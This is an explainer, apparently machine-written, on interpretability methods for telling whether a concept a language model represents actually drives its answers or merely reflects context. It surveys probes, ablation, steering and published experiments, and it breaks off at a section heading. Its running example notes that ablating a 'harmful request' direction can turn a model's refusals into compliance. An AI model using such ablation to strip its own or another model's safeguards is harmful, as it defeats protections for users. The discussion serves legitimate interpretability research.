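# Engine and dashboard concepts: when a concept represented in a language model drives its answer and when it only reflects the context

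## What it means for a concept to drive an answer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes many intermediate numbers from the preceding text. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of such networks, can recover information from these numbers, such as the topic of a question, whether a statement is false, or whether a request is harmful.

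A language model can represent the fact that a question concerns chemistry and still give exactly the answer it would have given without that information. An engine concept is a concept in the model's internal activity that, if changed, would change the answer in question through the process the model normally uses to produce it. A dashboard concept is also represented in that activity, and researchers can read it, but changing it would leave the answer the same. It is like a car's speedometer needle, which follows the speed closely but can be bent without slowing the car. Both labels are informal, and researchers more often write about information that is "decodable" and information that a model "causally uses".

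Someone who mistakes a dashboard concept for an engine attributes the answer to something that didn't affect it, and may raise an alarm about a model that was only representing what was in its prompt. The opposite mistake leads them to overlook the actual cause of the answer.

### Reading activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the model computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which researchers call an activation. The layers pass information along through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

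h_ℓ = h_0 + (what layer 1 added) + … + (what layer ℓ added)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

An activation of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. Many concepts appear to have a direction in that space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If w is a concept's direction, scaled to length one, the strength of the concept in an activation h is the inner product h·w. For example, in two dimensions, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the strength is 3. Barez and colleagues regard this picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The evidence they review suggests that other concepts lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces.

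A readout is any method that reports which concepts an activation carries without changing the activation. The most basic is the probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples. To build a probe for "harmful request", a researcher collects activations from prompts that people have marked as harmful or harmless, fits weights that separate the two groups, and applies the weights to new activations. A lens turns an activation into words. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the matrix that the model uses to convert its final activation into scores for the next token. The newer Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, on average over many contexts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, without labels and under the constraint that only a few are active at a time.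 A person or another model then looks at the texts that activate each feature and names it.

Information is decodable if a readout can recover it, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe may rely on a correlate, for instance by predicting a word's part of speech from how common the word is. The information may also be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. A probe with enough capacity can even fit noise. The names of SAE features carry a related risk. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a good description of a feature predicts which texts will activate it but doesn't confirm that the feature has any causal role.

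### Changing activations

To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers change an activation partway through a run, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the output with that of an unaltered run.

Ablation removes a component or a direction. Ablating a concept direction w of length one changes the activation h to h − (h·w)w, which turns (3, 4) in the toy space into (0, 4). Steering adds a multiple α of the direction, giving h + αw, so α = 2 turns (3, 4) into (5, 4). A swap replaces one concept's value with another's, such as "dog" with "cat", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

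Ablation tests whether the answer stays the same without the concept, and steering tests whether more of the concept pushes the output in a particular direction. A swap is a stricter test because the answer has to change to the specific one that fits the new value, which a merely damaged model is unlikely to produce. Any of these operations can mislead, since an artificial change may act through pathways the model doesn't normally use. The definition of an engine concept therefore includes the words "by the route the model normally uses".

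### Which answer, which input, which place

A concept is an engine or a dashboard only relative to a particular output, input and place in the network. "Chemistry" may have no effect on whether a model refuses a request, but determine the answer if the prompt ends by asking which school subject the request belongs to. Ablating "harmful request" may turn a refusal into compliance on a harmful prompt, but it changes nothing on a harmless one because the concept isn't there to remove.

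Place, meaning the layer and token position, is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a later token position copies information about a concept from an earlier position at layer 15. Changing the concept at the earlier position in layer 10 changes the answer. Changing it at the same position in layer 20 has no effect on the answer because the information has already been copied, even though the concept is still just as readable in the residual stream. Someone who says only that a model "uses the concept of harm" has not specified any of this.

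Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, counts an internal state as a representation of a feature when the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone finding their way by the map uses only the information about the streets. On this account, the map therefore represents the streets but not the ink, though Yetman adds that it could represent the ink under quite different conditions. Without a requirement that the information be used, almost everything would represent almost everything else, because correlations are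 everywhere.

Two details of the account carry over to language models. First, the use has to be relevant to the content. Soaking up spilled milk with the map does not exploit its information about Toronto. Similarly, if ablating "harmful request" made a model produce gibberish, its answers would change, but not in a way related to harm. A sensible control is to remove a random direction as well and see whether that does the same damage, and Barez and colleagues include random directions among their recommended baselines. Second, a concept can drive a wrong answer, just as a traveller who holds the compass rose the wrong way round is still using the map when they reliably go astray.

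Papers differ on whether a "feature" must have a causal role. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to causally affect its expression. Joshi and colleagues use the word for any subspace of a model's representations, regardless of its effects. A dashboard direction therefore counts as a feature only under the second definition, so readers who see the phrase "the model has a feature for deception" have to check which sense is meant.

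### Why models carry concepts they do not use

The way these models recall facts should produce idle concepts. For example, a model completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". At the token "Jordan", early layers combine the current token with the previous one, "Michael". The combination acts as a key for a kind of database lookup in the model's feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. These blocks write what the model has stored about Jordan into the residual stream, including basketball, Chicago and presumably much else. The word "sport" comes later in the sentence. Attention, the mechanism by which one token position fetches information from earlier ones, then brings "basketball" forward to the position where the model forms its answer.

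In this sentence, "basketball" is an engine concept and "Chicago" is a dashboard concept. If the sentence had continued "Michael Jordan spent most of his career in the city of", the roles would be reversed. The activation at "Jordan" is identical in both sentences because this type of model computes each position only from the tokens up to that point. Even an accurate readout of that activation alone therefore couldn't show which of the two concepts the answer will draw on, since that depends on the tokens that follow.

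Early lookup makes sense because training rewards the network for predicting every later token. An article about Jordan is more likely than most to mention a basketball stadium some paragraphs later, and a fact retrieved at his name can help predict many different continuations. Most of the retrieved facts will go unused in any particular sentence, but because layers only add to the residual stream, much of that information remains there for a probe or a lens to find.

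### Five cases that look alike in a readout

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, and a readout at the end of the prompt shows five concepts, all strong and accurate. Each could relate to the refusal in a different way.

| Relation to the refusal | Example of a concept | What happens if a researcher changes it |
|---|---|---|
| It drives this answer | "Harmful request" | The model complies |
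| The model stored it from the context and leaves it unused | "The message mentions a Tuesday" | The reply stays the same |
| It drives some other output | "The user is upset" | The model still refuses, in less gentle words |
| It is a consequence of the decision | "The user will be disappointed" | The model still refuses |
| It only correlates with the real driver | "Chemistry" | The model still refuses |

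Only "harmful request" is an engine for the choice between refusing and complying. Changing any of the other concepts doesn't affect that choice, so researchers need other tests to tell them apart. To see whether "the user is upset" affects the answer in another way, they have to measure something besides refusal, such as tone. To distinguish chemistry from the mention of a Tuesday, they can compare many prompts and see that only chemistry predicts refusals.

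A concept that results from the decision to refuse also predicts refusals, often better than the topic does, because it appears whenever the model refuses and at no other time. Researchers can distinguish the driver from a correlate by intervening on the driver. If they remove "harmful request" at an early layer, the refusal and the concept of expected disappointment both disappear, while "chemistry" remains because it came from the prompt. Timing gives a further hint, since a consequence cannot appear in an earlier layer than its cause. But a late concept can be both a consequence of earlier ones and an engine, because something has to carry the decision from the middle layers to the output, and changing that carrier will change the answer.

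A feature's label can also name a correlate of the concept the feature represents. Joshi and colleagues describe a feature that correlates with honesty in a set of texts where the honest ones also happen to be formal. Those texts alone can't establish whether the feature represents honesty or formality. A readout labeled "honesty" is then accurate on those texts, but the activation may represent formality instead.

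### Chemistry and harm in a hundred prompts

A concept can predict a model's answer well without influencing it, as an invented example shows. Out of 100 prompts, 50 mention chemistry and ask for something harmful, 5 mention chemistry harmlessly, and 45 do neither. The model refuses exactly when a prompt asks for something harmful. Each concept has the value one when present and zero when absent, so setting it to zero ablates it.

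| Prompts | Number | Normal answer | With "chemistry" at zero | With "harmful request" at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, harmful | 50 | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |
| Chemistry, harmless | 5 | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Neither | 45 | Complies | Complies | Complies |

Predicting a refusal whenever "chemistry" is present gives the right answer on 95 of the 100 prompts. Knowing whether "chemistry" is present removes about 0.76 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the model will refuse. This reduction is the mutual information between the two, the measure Yetman uses to define carrying information. Yet setting "chemistry" to zero changes none of the model's answers, while setting "harmful request" to zero changes 50.

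The chemistry readout's 95 per cent accuracy depends on the mix of prompts as much as on the model. If the mix is reversed for the same model, 5 chemistry prompts are harmful and 50 are harmless, alongside the same 45 prompts that are neither about chemistry nor harmful. The readout then predicts 55 refusals, but only 5 occur, so its accuracy falls to 50 per cent. "Harmful request" predicts every answer in both mixtures because the model acts on that concept.

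All the observational evidence against chemistry driving the answer in the original set comes from the five harmless chemistry questions. Without them, the two concepts would coincide on every prompt, and no readout could tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues use sentiment and topic to make the general point that researchers cannot test whether one concept varies independently of another unless they observe cases where only one changes.

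The same overlap can make an intervention misleading. A researcher who trains a probe for "harmful request" on the 95 prompts where the concepts coincide may find the chemistry direction instead, because it fits the labels perfectly. Ablating that direction would leave all 50 refusals in place, and the researcher might conclude that harm has no effect on the model's answers, even though the ablation had removed only the concept of chemistry.

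### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues rank such claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. The first, association, concerns whether A correlates with B. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The third, the counterfactual, concerns whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case, given what happened in that case. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

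An imagined probe that predicts the sentiment of a text from layer 12 with 92 per cent accuracy illustrates association. That result supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment or that the model uses it. The 95 correct predictions from "chemistry" are also evidence only of association.

An intervention lets a researcher make a stronger but still limited claim. If changing an activation changes how often a model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the conditions of the test. This doesn't establish that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, since other pathways may do the same job, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts people devise to get around a model's refusals. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. An ablation that turned ten refusals into compliance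 and ten compliant answers into refusals would change twenty answers without changing the refusal rate.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the counterfactual rung with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have written if its activation at layer 5 had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering this has three steps. The researcher infers the background factors that produced the observed run, sets the layer-5 activation to the Colosseum value, and computes the output with those background factors held fixed. If the output is "Rome", that result holds only for this run. Joshi and colleagues argue that the usual technique of copying an activation from one run into another performs only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional claims worded as counterfactuals.

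How much is missing in practice is debatable. A language model is a program, and researchers can record every number it computes. They can also hold the random choices of sampling fixed, rerun the same prompt with one activation altered, and see whether the answer changes. This seems to show what would have happened if that list of numbers had been different. It is harder to show what would have happened if the concept had been different. If a harmful request had been harmless, for example, many other things in the activation would probably have differed too, and the experimenter has to decide which of them to change as well. Strictly, calling a concept the engine of a particular answer is a claim of this harder kind, but experiments mostly measure an effect across a set of similar prompts.

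In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the reported method supports. The count depends on how they ranked verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use out of habit, without meaning to make a causal claim. Joshi and colleagues attribute the result to unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the papers' findings are unreliable.

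A concept is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if adding it to a run that lacks it makes the behaviour appear. In the chemistry example, the ablation shows that "harmful request" is necessary for the 50 refusals. To test whether it is also sufficient, a researcher would set it to one on the 50 harmless prompts and see whether the model refused them. Even if the model did refuse them, the concept might not be necessary for refusal in general, because the model might refuse requests for private data for a separate reason.

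The two papers disagree about what an ablation proves. Barez and colleagues treat it as the standard test of necessity. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual rung, because "without this, the output would have been different" is a claim about a particular input and requires deciding what else stays fixed. They still endorse testing both removal and insertion as a practical step towards supporting such a claim.

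An ablation that changes no answers is harder to interpret than one that does. Suppose that a model represents "harmful request" at two token positions, and that later layers produce a refusal if the concept is present at either. Ablating either copy alone changes no answers, but ablating both changes 50. A researcher who tried only single positions would mistake an engine concept for a dashboard concept. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that unchanged performance after removing information found by a probe does not show that the information is unused, since redundant copies or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour. The removal may also be incomplete, especially where a concept extends beyond the one direction that the researcher removed.

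Real networks rarely give results as clean as 0 and 50. Barez and colleagues report that the circuits researchers identify (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) are seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. If ablating a concept lowers the refusal rate from 90 to 60 per cent, the concept either drives some of the answers or contributes to all of them, and the average alone does not show which.

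## Grammar, arithmetic and gambling outcomes that can be read but may not be used

Much of the reasoning about decodable but unused information dates from 2019 and 2020, when researchers worked with networks far smaller than today's chatbots. They mostly studied grammar, because linguists had already labelled large collections of text with parts of speech, verb tenses and phrase boundaries. Later experiments use arithmetic, brackets and decisions about money. In several of them, researchers read a concept accurately from the model, intervened on it and saw little or no change in the answers. This may mean that the model doesn't use the concept or that the intervention missed it.

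### Early work on probes, 2019–2020

A probe may learn a task by itself and use the activations only to identify the word in front of it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, so "cat" might have label 17 wherever it appears and "run" label 3. A probe can only get these labels right by memorising which word has which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

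A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 per cent. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2 per cent and the hidden-layer probe 92.8 per cent, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5. The hidden-layer probe could learn almost any labelling of words, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo.

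*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions this baseline because a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, whereas in English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best strategy on the control task is pure memorisation, so the task may be too unlike real language for a fair comparison.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the networks tell the three cases apart. A probe could still read tense from these networks' representations of new sentences with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Probes were about as accurate on networks trained on a normal mix of tenses.

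Much of this information was present before training, because the networks started from pretrained word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model learned for each word from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the accuracy for tense fell to between 61 and 63 per cent. That is above chance, and whether tense could help with the task still made little difference.

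They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at a random place in half the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. The training did not penalise a network for keeping useless information, and a large network has the capacity to keep it.

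### Removing grammar from BERT

These experiments show that a network can carry information its task doesn't require. They don't show which information a given network uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing a property from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
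2. Project out the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, project out its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the stripped activations and measure how much worse it predicts words.

The repeated projection is called iterative nullspace projection. As a control, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. This accuracy was high because its input included the word it had to predict.

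| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
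| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about where a phrase starts did no harm, even though probes read it more accurately than grammatical relations. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal (p = 0.871). But six properties are too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation, and the number of directions removed varies enormously between them, so the results for individual properties are better evidence.

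Coarse part of speech is the clearest case of a property that BERT uses. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. Removing grammatical relations caused a larger drop, but that result is harder to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage.

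The errors after removing part of speech were also specifically grammatical. In a version of the experiment where the word to be predicted was hidden from BERT, it predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after.

Phrase boundaries look like dashboard concepts in the table, but only for that task and at that layer. When BERT could not see the word, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3. In the same version of the task, removing phrase boundaries did more damage in the middle layers than elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, which would make the readable information in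 the last layer a leftover.

### Extracting a digit in a given base

Nobody knows exactly which steps a model ought to take to predict a word, so it is hard to say in advance which concepts it should need. Arithmetic provides a clearer test because the formula is known. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and to return the digit at that position when N is written in base B. The formula is:

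answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. D is the digit's position, counted from the right starting at zero. For example, 500 in base 7 is 1313. For D = 1, 500 divided by 7 is about 71.4, which rounds down to 71, and the remainder after dividing 71 by 7 is 1. For D = 2, 500 divided by 49 rounds down to 10, and the remainder after dividing 10 by 7 is 3.

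Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer networks from different random starting points. The networks averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in their training data.

Linear probes recovered the formula's intermediate quantities from the trained networks, suggesting that the networks followed the formula step by step, but in some cases probes recovered these quantities nearly as well from untrained networks. Darade and Thorat measured the probes by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe accounts for, with a maximum of 1. At the token position of D, probes recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00, and N/B^D, both before and after rounding, with 0.96. The final answer was most readable late in the network, at the output positions, with an R² of 0.94. Predicting the same quantities directly from the raw values of N, B and D gave an R² of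 at most 0.50.

If the networks worked in these stages, the output positions would read the quotient N/B^D from the position of D, where it was most decodable. Darade and Thorat tested this by blocking attention from the output positions to that position. Accuracy stayed at 99.75 per cent when they blocked it in layers 4 to 9, although the quotient was highly decodable in those layers. Accuracy fell to 73.08 per cent when they blocked it in layers 0 and 1, and to 32.06 per cent when they blocked it in every layer. The output evidently depended on some information from the position of D, mostly from the earliest layers.

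To find out what it needed, the researchers replaced the values that the output positions read there with the corresponding values from a donor prompt. Suppose the original prompt asks for digit 1 of 500 in base 7, so the answer is 1. A donor that asks for digit 1 of 520 has a different quotient and the answer 4. If the network sent the quotient along this route, swapping in the donor's values should change the answer. But when the donor differed only in the number N, or only in the base B, the networks gave the original answer 100 per cent of the time. When it differed only in the digit position D, they gave the donor's answer 99.84 per cent of the time.

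This is unusually good evidence that a decodable quantity is a dashboard concept, at least for this route. A null result often means only that the intervention may have been too weak, but the same swap along the same route changed nearly every answer when D differed. The output positions used the value of D and not the quotient, even though a probe could decode the quotient alongside it.

It is only partly clear what the networks do instead. Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention routes that would preserve most of the accuracy. They kept about 28 per cent of the possible connections between positions and still got 93.40 per cent accuracy. In these reduced networks, N, B and D travel to the output positions along mostly separate routes and combine there late. How they combine is unknown, and the output positions might still compute something like the formula. The experiments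 rule out the narrower hypothesis that the networks compute the quotient at the position of D and send it on.

Darade and Thorat suggest why the unused quotient might exist. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so the operations that combine the three inputs at the output may also run at the position of D and produce similar quantities that nothing uses. Training may be part of the reason the quotient is unused, because it presented N, B and D in every possible order. When D comes first, its position has no access to the other two, so a network that relied on computing the quotient there would fail on those prompts.

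### Paper losses and realized losses

Concepts that matter to human decisions raise the same problem, but there is no formula to check against. One such concept is whether a loss is final. A gambler who is down 100 francs but still at the table has a "paper" loss, which becomes "realized" when the gambler settles up. The economist Alex Imas found that people tend to take more risk after paper losses and less after realized ones, a pattern called the realization effect. The usual explanation is that a paper loss still feels recoverable, which makes a bet that might cancel it more attractive, while settling up makes the loss final.

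Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, gave 25 language models short scenarios about earlier gains and losses and asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. The models responded to how the scenarios described the outcomes, but unlike people, who wager less after larger realized losses, they wagered more.

Walsh and Barkett then examined the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was open or settled, and subtracted the average activation for the open versions from the average for the settled ones. They used 756 pairs to compute this direction at layer 18. The settled version lay further along it than the open version in 91.1 per cent of 756 held-out pairs, and in 80.6 per cent of 324 pairs of casino and investment prompts that asked for a decision.

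Across all prompts, a reading one standard deviation higher along this direction went with a wager 84 francs higher. After Walsh and Barkett controlled for the subject of the scenario, the amount at stake and other features of the prompts, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the change in the reading had almost no correlation with the change in wager (r = 0.072) or in risk preference (r = 0.001).

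Steering had no clear effect either. Walsh and Barkett added between 50 and 150 units of the direction at the last token position, and in another run subtracted 50. Average wagers rose by 7 to 15 francs when they added it, but also by 12 francs when they subtracted it, and the median change was zero in every case. The average risk preference drifted downwards, from 0.09 points above the unsteered baseline at −50 to 0.08 points below it at +150. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell whether this is a small effect or noise.

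Walsh and Barkett think the direction probably tracks whether an outcome is settled but doesn't connect to the part that chooses a number. They argue that the push is unlikely to have been too weak, because pushing the opposite way should then have produced at least some reversal. This argument isn't convincing, since a push too weak to affect wagers one way would presumably be too weak the other way.

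Their own check also suggests that the intervention was weak. They asked Gemma to classify each scenario as "realized" or "paper", a question that depends directly on the concept. Adding 100 units of a similar direction raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent, and duplicated instructions in some prompts make even this result uncertain. If steering barely changes whether the model classifies a loss as settled, its failure to change a wager is poor evidence that wagers don't depend on that concept.

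Other features of the experiment limit the null result further. Walsh and Barkett steered one model at one layer and one token position, while the information may also reach the answer from earlier tokens. They could compare usable answers for only about 480 of the 648 prompts, partly because steering disrupted the format of the replies. They were also looking for the cause of a human-like effect that the models hadn't shown in the first place. The experiment supports a limited conclusion, that adding this direction at this point has little effect on Gemma's typical wager. (A large effect would have needed checks as well, because steering can create effects that a concept doesn't normally have.)

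### Two copies of the same fact

Even a strong, precise intervention can miss a concept that the model stores twice, as with the copies of "harmful request" at two token positions. Both copies can also lie within a single activation. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, h1 and h2, and both equal b, which is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false. The model answers "yes" when h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5.

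| b | Intervention | h1 | h2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | Delete h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | Delete both | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | Set h1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Here b completely determines the answer, but whether deleting a probe's direction reveals this depends on which probe the researcher trained. If the probe reads only h1, deleting h1 changes nothing, and the researcher would conclude that the model doesn't use b. A probe that weights h1 and h2 equally is also perfectly accurate, but projecting out its direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and changes the answer.

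In this example, inserting the concept is more informative than removing it. Either copy is enough to produce a "yes", so setting h1 to 1 when b is 0 changes the answer, even though deleting h1 when b is 1 does not. Training a new probe after the deletion would also expose the mistake, because the new probe could read b from h2.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) applied this second check to small networks. One task was parity, reporting at each point in a string of zeros and ones whether the number of ones so far is odd. Another was counting open brackets. Jiang ablated the direction ŵ that a probe had found, replacing each activation h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

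After the deletion, a new probe on the altered activations came within 0.02 of the original accuracy for 58 of 60 trained networks. For a transformer that counted brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after. For Mamba, a type of network that carries a running state forward instead of using attention, it went from 0.987 to 0.988 on parity.

Jiang also checked whether deleting the probe's direction did damage merely because activations vary a lot along it. For each network in this comparison, they drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. Deleting any of these did less damage, so the effect was specific to the probe's direction. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. For parity, the loss of accuracy is at most 4.9 per cent in the main text, but 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for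 the transformer in an appendix.

Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a drop near zero shows whether a model needs the quantity. This is straightforward for small drops, since the quantity is still in the model. But large drops are more informative than this conclusion suggests. If the model in the example answered "yes" only when the sum exceeded 1.5, deleting h1 would turn a "yes" into a "no" while leaving b readable in h2. That would show that the answer depends on one of the places where the model stores b, although it wouldn't test what happens without b.

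Jiang then used the same repeated projection as Elazar and colleagues. One of the networks was a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters that Jiang had further trained on parity. At its last layer, deleting the probe's single direction removed 0.02 per cent of its accuracy above chance. Deleting up to 256 directions at roughly its last two layers removed 89 per cent, while deleting the same number of random directions removed about 1 per cent. Parity is clearly an engine concept here, because it is the answer itself and almost no computation follows the last layer, but deleting only one direction had made it look like a dashboard concept.

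Repeated projection also has limits. In the bracket-counting networks, Jiang removed 100 of 128 dimensions, but the probes still performed above chance. Removing 100 random dimensions eliminated 59 per cent of the transformer's accuracy above chance. On pretrained models, the probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 comparisons.

The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. Jiang deleted 23 directions from the last layer of a small Mamba network, after which a new probe for parity scored 51.4 per cent, close to guessing. The network still solved the task. Since only a normalisation step and the output step come after that layer, the answer must still have been in the activation in a form that linear probes couldn't detect. A probe can therefore miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a related case in image models that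 count objects. Replacing the activations for some parts of an image changed the count, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

### Attention and repair in later layers

Information can also influence an answer by determining which tokens the model attends to. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order, so that "([{" continues with "}". A probe could decode depth, the number of brackets still open, from the residual stream, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values on harder versions of the task. Removing the probe's directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. But blocking attention from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match reduced accuracy on distant pairs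 by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by about 1 point.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model encodes depth but doesn't use it for prediction. But they also report that depth helps determine where attention goes. They found this by intervening on the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares to choose which positions to read. Both findings can hold if depth helps the model find the right bracket but no longer matters once the model has found it. In that case the model would use depth, but not the depth information left in the residual stream. Jiang's bracket-counting networks depended heavily on depth, which doesn't contradict these findings because Jiang trained them to report it.

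Later layers can restore information that an experimenter has removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, leaving the input words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual, because BERT had largely recovered the information from what remained.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a possible case of such repair in models that accept sound as input. The difference between harmful and harmless requests could be decoded almost perfectly at every layer tested, though the repetitive wording of the harmless prompts probably helped. Ablating this difference at layer 8 changed the model's tendency to refuse only about one seventieth as much as ablating it at layer 16. Ablating it across a run of layers at once had 85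 per cent of the layer-16 effect. Later layers may have been repairing the single-layer ablations, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because the run included layer 15, which has a large effect by itself.

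## The language of a passage in Claude Sonnet 4.5

An intervention that leaves an answer unchanged is easier to interpret when the same intervention changes other answers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with "French". The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

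They located the representation with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian J describes how small changes to a middle-layer activation affect the final-layer activation after the remaining layers run. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the final activation changes as the j-th number in the middle activation changes. A small change δ to the middle activation therefore changes the final activation by about Jδ. For example, in two dimensions, if the rows of J are (2, 0) and (1, 3), then δ = (0.1, 0) changes the final activation by about (0.2, 0.1).

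Every prompt has many Jacobians, one for each pair of a position t, where the change occurs, and a position t′ at or after it, where the effect appears. Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over these pairs and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text resembling the model's training data:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

This gives one matrix for each layer ℓ. The readout for an activation h at that layer is:

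lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Multiplying h by J_ℓ estimates what the activation contributes, on average, to the final layer at the current and later positions. Norm rescales the result as the model does before it produces output. The matrix W_U converts a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. At each layer, a token's row of W_U J_ℓ serves as the concept direction for that word.

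The logit lens is the J-lens calculation without J_ℓ, so it assumes that middle layers already use the final layer's coordinates. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer for a general audience, compares the two on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the top J-lens word at layers 22 to 24 is "spiders". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

Gurnee and colleagues number Sonnet 4.5's layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth. J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third. Coherent concepts appear from about layer 38 to layer 92, and after that the readout mainly shows the next word of the output.

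### Why the lens can't show what a concept is doing

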